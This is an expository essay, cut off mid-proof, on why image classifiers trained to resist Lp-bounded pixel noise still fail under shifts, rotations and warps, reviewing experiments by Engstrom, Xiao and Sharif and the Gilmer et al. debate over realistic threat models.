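# Why Lp-robust models stay vulnerable to spatial attacks: the debate over threat models

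## What an Lp ball leaves out: shifts, rotations and warps

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "horse" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Two research groups independently described the effect around 2013. It was startling because noise too faint to notice could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

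Any claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The altered versions of an image that the threat model allows form its perturbation set. Most research has used an Lp ball as this set, which limits how much the pixel values can change. Since about 2018 researchers have argued over whether Lp balls describe anything a real attacker would do. Part of the evidence is that classifiers trained to withstand changes inside an Lp ball still fail when somebody shifts the image a few pixels, rotates it or warps it slightly.

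### Distances, balls and adversarial training

Treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour. The Lp distance between an image x and an altered copy x′ is

$$\|x-x'\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, this is the sum of all the changes, and with p = 2, it is ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates, so L∞ is the largest change to any single value. L0 denotes the number of values that changed. The Lp ball of radius ε around x contains every image whose Lp distance from x is at most ε, and ε is the attacker's budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses the customary L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST (28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits) and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour photographs in ten classes).

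Lp balls are appealing partly because norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. A better reason is that two images close enough in an Lp norm look alike, so it is fair to ask a classifier to give the same answer throughout a small enough ball.

The standard way to get such a classifier is adversarial training. At each step the trainer looks for the altered image in the ball on which the network does worst, and trains on that one. In symbols, the trainer seeks network weights w that solve

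$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where y is the correct label, δ is the change to the image, and the loss 𝓛 is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Solving the inner maximum exactly is out of reach for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This algorithm works out which small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest, steps that way, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and a feeble attack will make that number look better than it should.

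In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) expand the average worst-case loss, for p strictly between 1 and infinity, as the ordinary loss plus ε times the average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels, plus terms that vanish faster than ε. When ε is small, this training therefore shrinks the gradient at the training images, making the loss less steep in every pixel direction. The flatter region does not seem to extend very far past the edge of the ball. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained at an L∞ budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, had 72.98% robust accuracy at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2.

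### Moving a square by one pixel

Take a 32×32 greyscale image, black except for a white 16×16 square in the middle, and move the square one pixel to the right. Hardly anyone would notice. But the 16 pixels along the square's old left edge have gone from 1 to 0, and the 16 pixels just beyond its old right edge have gone from 0 to 1. So 32 pixels have changed by the full range, which gives

L∞ = 1, L2 = √32 ≈ 5.7, L1 = 32.

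The L∞ distance is about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) also used the one-pixel shift to argue against L2 in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. Most shifts of less than a pixel fall outside the L∞ ball too. Moving the square by a fraction t of a pixel and blending neighbouring values changes the same 32 pixels by t, so a ball of radius 8/255 allows a shift of only about three hundredths of a pixel.

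The ball does allow a change that brightens or darkens each of the 1,024 pixels by 8/255. This change has an L2 size of 1.0 and an L1 size of 32.1, so in L1, faint noise over the whole picture is practically the same size as a one-pixel shift. The L∞ size of a shift is 1 whether the picture moves by one pixel or five.

### Why a larger ε does not help

Raising ε until the L∞ ball around the square includes its shifted copy requires ε = 1, and a ball that large contains every possible image. Even at ε = 0.5, no classifier can be right throughout the balls around images of two different classes. The uniform grey image, with 0.5 in every pixel, lies in the ball around every image, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 differs from 0.5 by more than 0.5. If a classifier labels the grey image "cat", it is wrong somewhere in the ball around every truck.

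Enlarging an L2 or L1 ball creates a similar problem. Goodfellow's slides include a search through MNIST for digits of different classes that lie close together, excluding 1s because many of them look like 7s. One pair, a 7 and a 9, is 3.21 apart in L2 and 19.9 apart in L1. Both distances are smaller than the corresponding distances between the white square and its shifted copy, so a ball large enough to include the shifted square would also include the 9 if it were centered on that 7. The comparison is rough because the pictures differ in size and content.

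Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examine whether a small Lp distance is necessary and sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary, because a shifted or rotated photograph can look like the original and still be far from it in Lp distance. They give two examples from CIFAR-10: a dog that a network labelled as a cat after the change, and a horse that it labelled as a truck. Each changed image is at least 0.87 from its original in L∞, where the maximum is 1, and at least 15.83 in L2, and differs from it in at least 3,010 of 3,072 values.

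Whether a small Lp distance is sufficient for two images to look alike is harder to settle, because testing it requires human participants. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images. For each norm, one group saw original images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images at about the same Lp distance from the originals but designed to mislead people as well as networks. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

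| Distance from the original | Dataset | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Built to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These distances are large by current standards. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 that Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues allow on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). Sharif and colleagues grant that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds, so their study is weak evidence against the balls in use today but better evidence against enlarging them. In colour, the one-pixel shift of the square has an L2 distance of √96 ≈ 9.8, so an L2 ball of radius 6 is too small to contain it, yet that ball already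 contains pictures that people mislabel 43% of the time.

The same study looked at replacing Lp distance with SSIM, an image similarity score that tracks human judgements of quality and has a maximum of 1. The horse and its rotated copy scored 0.36, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89.

### What a guarantee covers and what networks do

People often confuse two separate claims. The first is that a guarantee for the ball does not extend to images outside it, such as the shifted image. This is a matter of logic, and it would be true even if every Lp-robust model handled shifts perfectly. The second is that actual Lp-robust networks make errors on shifted, rotated and warped images. The first claim does not imply the second, and there are reasons to hope the networks would handle these images well. Training a network to ignore faint noise might make it depend more on overall shape,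 which survives a shift. Convolutional networks also apply the same filters at every position, which should help too.

Most formal verification tools cover Lp balls, according to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), and geometric changes need separate methods. One of these, Semantify-NN, builds the angle or shift into the network as an extra input, so existing tools can check a small range of angles or shifts instead of a ball of pixel changes. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA present a dedicated verifier for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. The evidence that actual Lp-robust networks remain vulnerable to such changes comes from attacks.

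### Rotations and translations

The simplest spatial attack turns the image by an angle θ and slides it by δu pixels one way and δv the other. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\\delta v\end{pmatrix}$$

An attacker who rotates and shifts an image chooses three numbers, an angle and two distances, compared with 3,072 for a pixel-by-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. The shift limit was 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that they used at 299 pixels across. They filled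 the empty corners with black.

They searched for the worst transformation in three ways. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counts an image as misclassified if any of them causes an error. Worst-of-10 tries ten random combinations and keeps the worst. The gradient attack takes 200 PGD steps in the three parameters. It was the weakest of the three, although gradient attacks are strong against Lp balls. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 92.6% on clean images to 62.7% under the gradient attack, 20.1% under worst-of-10 and 2.8% under grid search.

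To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift. The surface had many low local peaks and, on MNIST, wide flat stretches. Gradient ascent stops at the nearest peak or, on flat stretches, finds no slope to follow. They suspect that having so few parameters makes this worse, presumably because a stalled climb has few other directions to take. So a spatial evaluation that relies on gradients alone can overstate robustness by tens of percentage points. An attacker also needs no access to the network's internals, since trying ten guesses and checking the outputs is quite effective.

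| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | One random transformation | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | L∞ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Random rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
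| CIFAR-10 | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, L∞ training made the network much more vulnerable to spatial attacks, because it handled shifts badly. With shifts alone, the L∞-trained network had 34.1% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary one; with rotations alone, the two were about level. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network scored three points higher under the full grid, 6.0% against 2.8%, but slightly lower when the attack used only shifts or only rotations. It's hard to read much into a difference that small.

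Ordinary networks also fail against spatial attacks, so Lp training cannot be the sole cause. On CIFAR-10, they were already sensitive to position and angle, and L∞ training left that sensitivity largely unchanged. Engstrom and colleagues describe L∞ and spatial robustness as largely orthogonal, and when they added L∞ noise to a rotation and shift, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. (A later proof shows that the two kinds of robustness can conflict.) Even without an attacker, a single random rotation and shift lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

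Ordinarily trained networks still fail on rotated and shifted images when the whole picture stays in the frame, so cropping does not explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by putting each image on a black canvas large enough to hold it after any allowed transformation, and training networks on the padded images. Grid accuracy for ordinary training was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, the latter only half of what it had been without the canvas. They ran this control on ordinary and augmented networks, but not on L∞-trained ones.

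The remedy that worked best was adversarial training with a different perturbation set. For each training image, worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet it raised grid accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy, whereas adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised grid accuracy by less than 2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10. Combining worst-of-10 training with a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each test image brought grid accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. These architectures can evidently cope with much of the attack once training includes it, though on ImageNet grid accuracy remained some 20 points below clean accuracy.

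### Warps

A rotation moves the whole picture rigidly. The attack that Xiao and colleagues proposed, StAdv, gives every pixel its own small displacement, which makes 2,048 numbers for a 32×32 image. For pixel i of the new image, a flow vector (Δu, Δv) points to the place in the original from which to take the value. That place usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the four surrounding ones, weighting each by how near it is. This is bilinear interpolation:

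$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}^{(i)}=\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}}x^{(q)}\,\big(1-|u^{(i)}-u^{(q)}|\big)\big(1-|v^{(i)}-v^{(q)}|\big)$$

Here (u⁽ⁱ⁾, v⁽ⁱ⁾) is the place that the flow vector points to, and 𝒩 is the set of its four neighbours. The attacker can differentiate this formula with respect to the flow and so use gradients. With no restraint the flow could scramble the picture, so the attack minimises a misclassification term plus a constant times a smoothness penalty:

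$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{flow}}=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u^{(p)}-\Delta u^{(q)})^2+(\Delta v^{(p)}-\Delta v^{(q)})^2}$$

The first sum runs over all pixels p, and the second over the pixels adjacent to p. The penalty depends only on differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. If the white square and its background both shift by one pixel, every displacement is the same and the penalty is zero, while the L∞ distance is as large as it can be.

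On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, StAdv produced the attacker's chosen label more than 98% of the time. To test whether people could spot the warping in larger photographs, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers an original and a warped copy side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the warped copy in 47% of 2,740 judgements, where random guessing would give 50%.

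Against networks trained with PGD in an L∞ ball, StAdv succeeded 28–50% of the time on MNIST and 32–49% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1–3% and 14–21% for a strong pixel-value attack. These rates aren't directly comparable, because StAdv penalizes the flow without setting a hard limit on it, and the penalty can't be converted into an L∞ budget. StAdv can do more damage under a fixed limit. In that setting, Dai and colleagues measured 6.34% accuracy for an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, but the same network kept 51.00% accuracy under Elastic, another flow-field attack.

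### Newer networks

The rotation figures for L∞-trained networks describe models of the late 2010s. More recent tests of ordinary networks show milder effects, though the tests also differ. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), two widely used vision models, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, still gave inconsistent answers for crops of the same photograph that differed by a single pixel. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested shifts of up to six pixels, wrapping the image around so that nothing was lost at the edges. Under the worst shift, a very small ordinary vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) lost 25% of its accuracy, and a larger one lost 14%. A redesign aimed at shifts cut the loss to 2% or less. Size may help in general. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023) found that those with more parameters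 held up better against worst-case combinations of geometric changes.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) provides some of the closest recent evidence on adversarially trained networks. It covers small camera movements and uses standard benchmark networks for verification software, including PGD-trained ones. For camera roll of up to 5°, which just rotates the image, the verifier certified 61% of MNIST cases and 69% of CIFAR-10 cases as robust. For pitch of up to 5°, which changes the perspective, it certified 5% and 10%. It certified no traffic-sign cases, but those networks had already done badly against plain Lp attacks, and 178 of the checks timed out.

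## Which changes real attackers can make: the argument of Gilmer and colleagues, and the replies

Errors on rotated and warped images are a security problem only if some attacker can make such changes and has a reason to. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at well over fifty papers that proposed defences against small changes to an input, and asked what attacker those defences would stop. Their argument has four premises:

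1. Anyone who justifies a defence by security must model an attacker who could plausibly exist.
2. No compelling real case requires the attacker's change to be indistinguishable from the original.
3. Even if such a case turned up, Lp distance would be a poor measure of what people can distinguish.
4. Defences built for Lp balls often raise the error rate on ordinary images, and they do not carry over to other attacks.

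Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the security motivation for Lp robustness is weak. They exempt from this criticism all research on small perturbations that has a purpose other than security. They also exempt some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which started from attacks that people were already carrying out.

### Does the work need a security motive?

Gilmer and colleagues ask for at least one motivating example from a real system for every set of rules that researchers study in the name of security. The usual reply is that Lp work has other purposes. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique with Gilmer, had described the norm ball a month earlier as a toy game for basic research and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study.

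The toy game lets researchers test a classifier without labeling every attack image. Testing on arbitrary images requires the right label for each one, and paying people to provide them is slow and expensive. Inside a small enough ball, the researcher can assume that the altered image has the same label as the original. On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the class, whether or not people can see the change, because the aim is to test as much of the input space as possible.

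In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give two more reasons to study attacks: to measure how far machines are from human abilities, and to find rare failures. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. This second reason gives only limited support for Lp balls, because the search covers only the chosen perturbation set, and an Lp ball leaves out accidents such as a camera being nudged sideways.

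None of this contradicts Gilmer and colleagues, whose conclusion covers only work that claims to improve security. They suggest that researchers present these defences as contributions to machine learning instead. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that work on small-norm changes can be useful basic research and may later affect security.

### Five action spaces

An attacker's action space is the set of inputs the attacker can submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five types of action space, based on whether the attacker must start from a given input and what the submitted input must look like.

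| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that people cannot detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep what it shows | Pirated streams |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Evading a face-recognition blacklist |
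| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that scans for copyrighted video. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping or a recording of a television screen, both of which pirates really use, as long as they can follow the fight. The spatial attacks of the late 2010s fit this action space well, because viewers can still follow a fight when the picture is tilted or slightly warped.

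In the blacklist case, a group of banned people wants to get any one member into a restricted area. Cameras scan for their faces, and guards who wouldn't recognize them watch for anything odd. The intruder can wear any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. The size of the change to the intruder's face hardly matters, because nobody at the entrance sees the face without the disguise.

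Spammers can compose a message or image from scratch provided it delivers the advertisement, and malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that leaves it working. The phone thief has no audience to deceive. (A phone that checks depth as well as appearance forces the thief to build a physical object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits as a separate matter.)

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case for the first row, where the attacker's change must be invisible. Attackers often gain from being harder to notice, because they can deny what they did or use the same trick for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one, or start from a different input. Not finding an example doesn't prove that none exists. They call their cases sketches and allow that a realistic example may emerge.

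### The standard rules and the stop sign

Most of the defence papers used what Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may add a change whose Lp norm is at most ε, and wins if the classifier makes an error. The defender moves first, so the attacker can tailor the change to the finished network.

The standard rules come closest to the indistinguishable row of the table, but they fit it badly. They exclude the one-pixel shift, for instance, and raising ε does not solve the problem. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have reason to be suspicious, and a fixed ε cannot account for either.

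The most common motivating example was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it while people see nothing wrong. Someone who wants to cause a crash doesn't need to be subtle. They could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs down, so the car must cope with a missing sign anyway. A sign classifier that resists faint noise but misreads more ordinary signs might not be an improvement. Carlini and colleagues defend Lp research but grant that real adversaries may have little financial motive to attack self-driving cars.

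Two other examples have a similar problem, because a person checks the machine's answer and the attacker does better with a method that fools the person as well. A driver could print a subtly altered licence plate to avoid traffic-camera fines, but a plate-reading error would bring in a human reviewer, who would read it correctly. A clear spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs defeats the reviewer too. A forger who alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount still risks being caught by the bank teller who looks at the image afterwards.

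The main reply is that any realistic attacker can make small Lp changes, even if real attackers would rather do something cruder. According to Carlini and colleagues, Lp robustness does not guarantee robustness under realistic threat models, but a model that lacks the first almost certainly lacks the second. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, likewise call Lp robustness a necessary but not sufficient condition.

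The logic is easy to write down. Let A(S) be a network's robust accuracy against the worst changes in a perturbation set S. If the Lp ball B lies inside the set S of changes open to a real attacker, then

$$A(S)\ \le\ A(B)\ \le\ \text{clean accuracy}$$

The second inequality holds because the ball includes the unaltered image.

The reply depends on B lying inside S. That is plausible for a pirate, who controls every pixel of the uploaded file and whose viewers would not mind faint noise. It is less plausible for someone who paints a road sign but cannot control the weather or the camera. For malware, a small change to the numbers that a detector computes may not correspond to any working program.

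The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the bad input is to find. An attacker who can neither see the network nor query it may never find the noise pattern that causes an error. A(B) is also only an upper limit on A(S), so raising it from 0% to 90% can leave A(S) at zero if S contains another easy attack. The reply therefore gives a good reason to distrust a system that fails inside the ball when the attacker controls the pixels, but much less reason to expect that work on the ball will make the system safer. Gilmer and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to recommend starting with simple random transformations, because resisting them is also a necessary step towards resisting a skilled attacker and is easier to measure.

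### The test set attack

Under the standard rules, an attacker can also submit the image unaltered and hope that the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Its chance of success is the ordinary test error. Many of the defences they reviewed raise that error, which makes the defended network more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended one.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, the ordinary network mislabelled 7.4% of clean images and the L∞-trained one 19.8%. An attacker who submits random test images would therefore need about 14 tries on average to find an error in the first and about 5 in the second. This difference matters little to an attacker with unlimited tries, who would soon find an error in either network and could then keep submitting the same image. It matters more on a site that bans users after one rejected upload.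 The attack also works only if the attacker doesn't care which image gets through. A troll who wants to post any offensive picture on a social network can choose among thousands, but the pirate has to stream this particular fight.

People with no expertise carry out attacks of this kind. Gilmer and colleagues collected tweets from users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The users had fooled it with, among other things, a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

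Gilmer and colleagues conclude that we should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises test error. Their intuition is that a classifier can only become easier to attack if it is wrong on a larger volume of the inputs available to the attacker. They also cite an earlier proof that test error and L2 robustness are tightly linked for one artificial high-dimensional dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors even when test error was below one in a hundred million. Nobody had shown that this link is equally tight for photographs.

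A subsection of the paper presents Goodfellow's dissent. He argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His counterexample is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It produces only one altered image for each original, so the set of images it can reach has zero volume. Yet most undefended networks misclassify those images with very high probability.

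Goodfellow would instead choose a model by estimating how often attackers will turn up. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by c percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by r points. If attacks make up a share q of the inputs, the defence pays off when

$$q>\frac{c}{c+r}$$

For one ImageNet defence of the time, adversarial logit pairing, the threshold was 7.1%. Goodfellow warns that measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since a stronger attack or a different threat model could lower it. The threshold is therefore quite sensitive to the assumed attack. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, L∞ training lowered clean accuracy by 12.4 points and raised accuracy against the worst rotation and shift by 3.2 points. Against such attacks, the L∞-trained network is the better choice only when more than about 79% of inputs are attacks. On MNIST it is never the better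 choice, because it is less accurate on both clean and attacked images.

I think the dissent is right about volume: a simple count of errors doesn't capture how easily an attacker can exploit them.

It still gives clean accuracy most of the weight where attacks are rare, so in practice a defence that misclassifies many ordinary images does badly under both positions.

### Background pixels and random lines

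The remaining claim is that Lp defences do not protect against other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with the strongest MNIST defence of the time, a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained within an L∞ ball of radius 0.3. Many researchers had tried to break it with perturbations inside that ball, and none had succeeded.

Gilmer and colleagues changed the rules to content preservation, which lets the attacker make changes of any visibility as long as the picture still clearly shows the original digit. They marked as foreground every pixel brighter than 0.7 and any pixel within two steps of one, where each step is horizontal or vertical. The attack could then set the background pixels to any value. Under this attack the network's robust accuracy was 0%. The altered images were so far from the originals, in every Lp norm, that a ball around an original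 large enough to include them would also have included digits of other classes. Better defences under the standard rules were therefore unlikely to help.

A second attack drew a line at a random angle across the digit. It used no knowledge of the network's weights, architecture or training data, and needed a median of 6 queries to cause an error. If every line had the same chance of success, that chance would be roughly 11–13%.

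By the conventions of the field, neither attack breaks the defence. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the defender's stated threat model, though they consider attacks outside it important and useful research. Gilmer and colleagues call the defence's failure unsurprising. They tested one network on small pictures of digits, where the background is easy to separate from the content. Their result shows that a defence that works extremely well inside its Lp ball can be useless against a crude attack that preserves the content equally well.

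The toy-problem defence is weakest on generalisation. Goodfellow had hoped that something simple would solve the norm-ball game and also do well on inputs that are hard to label. But he reported in a lecture that the best results came from training directly on the quantity being measured, and that the defences did not generalise beyond the ball. The game is also hard to score. Computing Lp robustness exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient algorithm solves every case, and three papers had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than first reported. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend, among other things, testing on transformations held out of training.

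Lp training can help against some changes outside the Lp ball. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that improving adversarial robustness also improved robustness to corrupted images. But the benefit depends on the kind of change, and random corruption is an easier test than a search for the worst visible alteration.

### How evasion is done in practice

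Evidence on real attackers has accumulated since 2018, mostly from phishing, where criminals copy the look of a company's website to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) brought together academics and practitioners and published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection. In his slides, Apruzzese (2023) reports that the vast majority of the evasive pages were unlike anything in the detector's training set. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found techniques known for decades.

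In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) study a much larger sample of 451,514 phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, imitating 270 brands. They ran detectors that compare a page's logo or screenshot with those of known brands, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Attackers had removed logos, recoloured them, or written "facebook" in capitals in a different font. Some had removed the login form that a detector looks for. These changes are visible but keep the deception working, so they belong in the content-constrained row of the table.

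Even ordinary redesigns lowered detection rates. The detector Phishpedia caught 74.5% of pages that imitated brands on its list, and 88.0% after Ji and colleagues added newer versions of the logos and screenshots. When they included brands missing from the list, the rate fell to 70.5%.

Faint pixel changes also fooled several detectors in Ji and colleagues' own experiments, so an attacker could exploit perturbations inside the Lp ball. A person looking through failures is more likely to spot a missing logo than faint noise, so the study cannot rule out that some attackers already use such noise. But it does show that many attackers succeed without faint noise. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients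 to evade detection. Changes made without access to the model are more practical against these detectors.

Researchers still measure robustness mainly with Lp balls. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe the usual benchmark, RobustBench, which ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at a single ε. They object that the ranking depends on the chosen ε. When they varied it on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2. They propose plotting accuracy over the whole range of ε for L0, L1, L2 and L∞, which removes the dependence on a single budget but still uses only Lp distances. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) also test their defence with Lp attacks, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small set of photographs. They care about interpretability as well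 as security, since a model that changes its answer after an invisible change evidently relies on something people do not see. This reason is close to the alternative justification that Gilmer and colleagues had asked for.

Habit partly explains this persistence, but the ball is also practical. Rando and colleagues point out that it let researchers compare methods numerically and search for strong attacks automatically. They find that both are harder with language models, where attackers may type anything and success means producing "harmful" text. They also describe the Lp problem as still largely unsolved. An alternative to the ball therefore has to describe real attackers better and still be precise enough for researchers to tell whether a defence has worked.

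## Training against several kinds of perturbation at once

One alternative keeps the Lp ball and adds other perturbation sets, such as all rotations up to 30° and all shifts up to 3 pixels. The threat model stays exact, so researchers can still measure whether a defence works. Worst-of-10 training also showed that networks trained on rotations and shifts can learn to handle most of them. But the defender has to deploy a single classifier that handles every attack on the list, and a network that resists one kind of attack may fail against another.

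### Two ways to count errors

Let S(x) be the altered versions of an image x that a perturbation set S allows. The risk of a classifier f against S is one minus its robust accuracy:

$$R(f;S)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x')\ne y\ \text{ for some } x'\in S(x)\big]$$

For n perturbation sets, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two risks:

$$R_{\mathrm{union}}=R(f;\,S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n),\qquad R_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R(f;S_i)$$

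Suppose a network withstands L∞ noise on 70% of images and rotations on 70%. Its average accuracy is 70%, but its union accuracy, the share of images on which it withstands both attacks, could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap. Union accuracy is the right measure for security because an attacker who can choose a method for each image will use whichever one works. Average accuracy is more useful for seeing how robustness to one type of attack trades off against robustness to another.

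Each risk has a matching training strategy, and both strategies run all n attacks on every training image. The "max" strategy trains only on the altered version with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the altered versions. The computation therefore grows in proportion to n. A single search over the whole union of perturbation sets would take less computation, but Tramèr and Boneh suspect that it is hard to design when the sets barely overlap, as with L1 and L∞ balls.

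### Why robustness to noise and to shifts can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that the two kinds of robustness conflict in an artificial problem with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input has one strong feature at a known position and d weak ones:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N(y,\,1/\alpha^2),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$$

Here α is a fixed constant, and the second number in each bracket is the variance. When d is large, a single weak feature barely helps predict the class, but the sum of all the weak features predicts it well.

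1. An L∞ attacker with budget 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature hardly changes, because 2η is small.
2. A classifier that resists this noise must therefore rely on the strong feature.
3. A spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, swapping it with the weak feature there. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. The attacker can put a weak feature that happens to have the wrong sign in the strong one's place, and the strong value is then hard to pick out among the others.
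4. A classifier could ignore all N positions and add up the remaining weak features, which would defeat the spatial attack. But L∞ noise can overturn all of those features.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. The spatial attacker can take an input of class +1 and make its strong position point to −1 while the weak features still point to +1. The L∞ attacker can produce almost the same pattern from an input of class −1. A classifier can hardly tell these inputs apart, so if it is right about one it is usually wrong about the other. Theorem 2 states the result:

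$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}\ \ge\ \tfrac12-O\big(1/\sqrt N\big)$$

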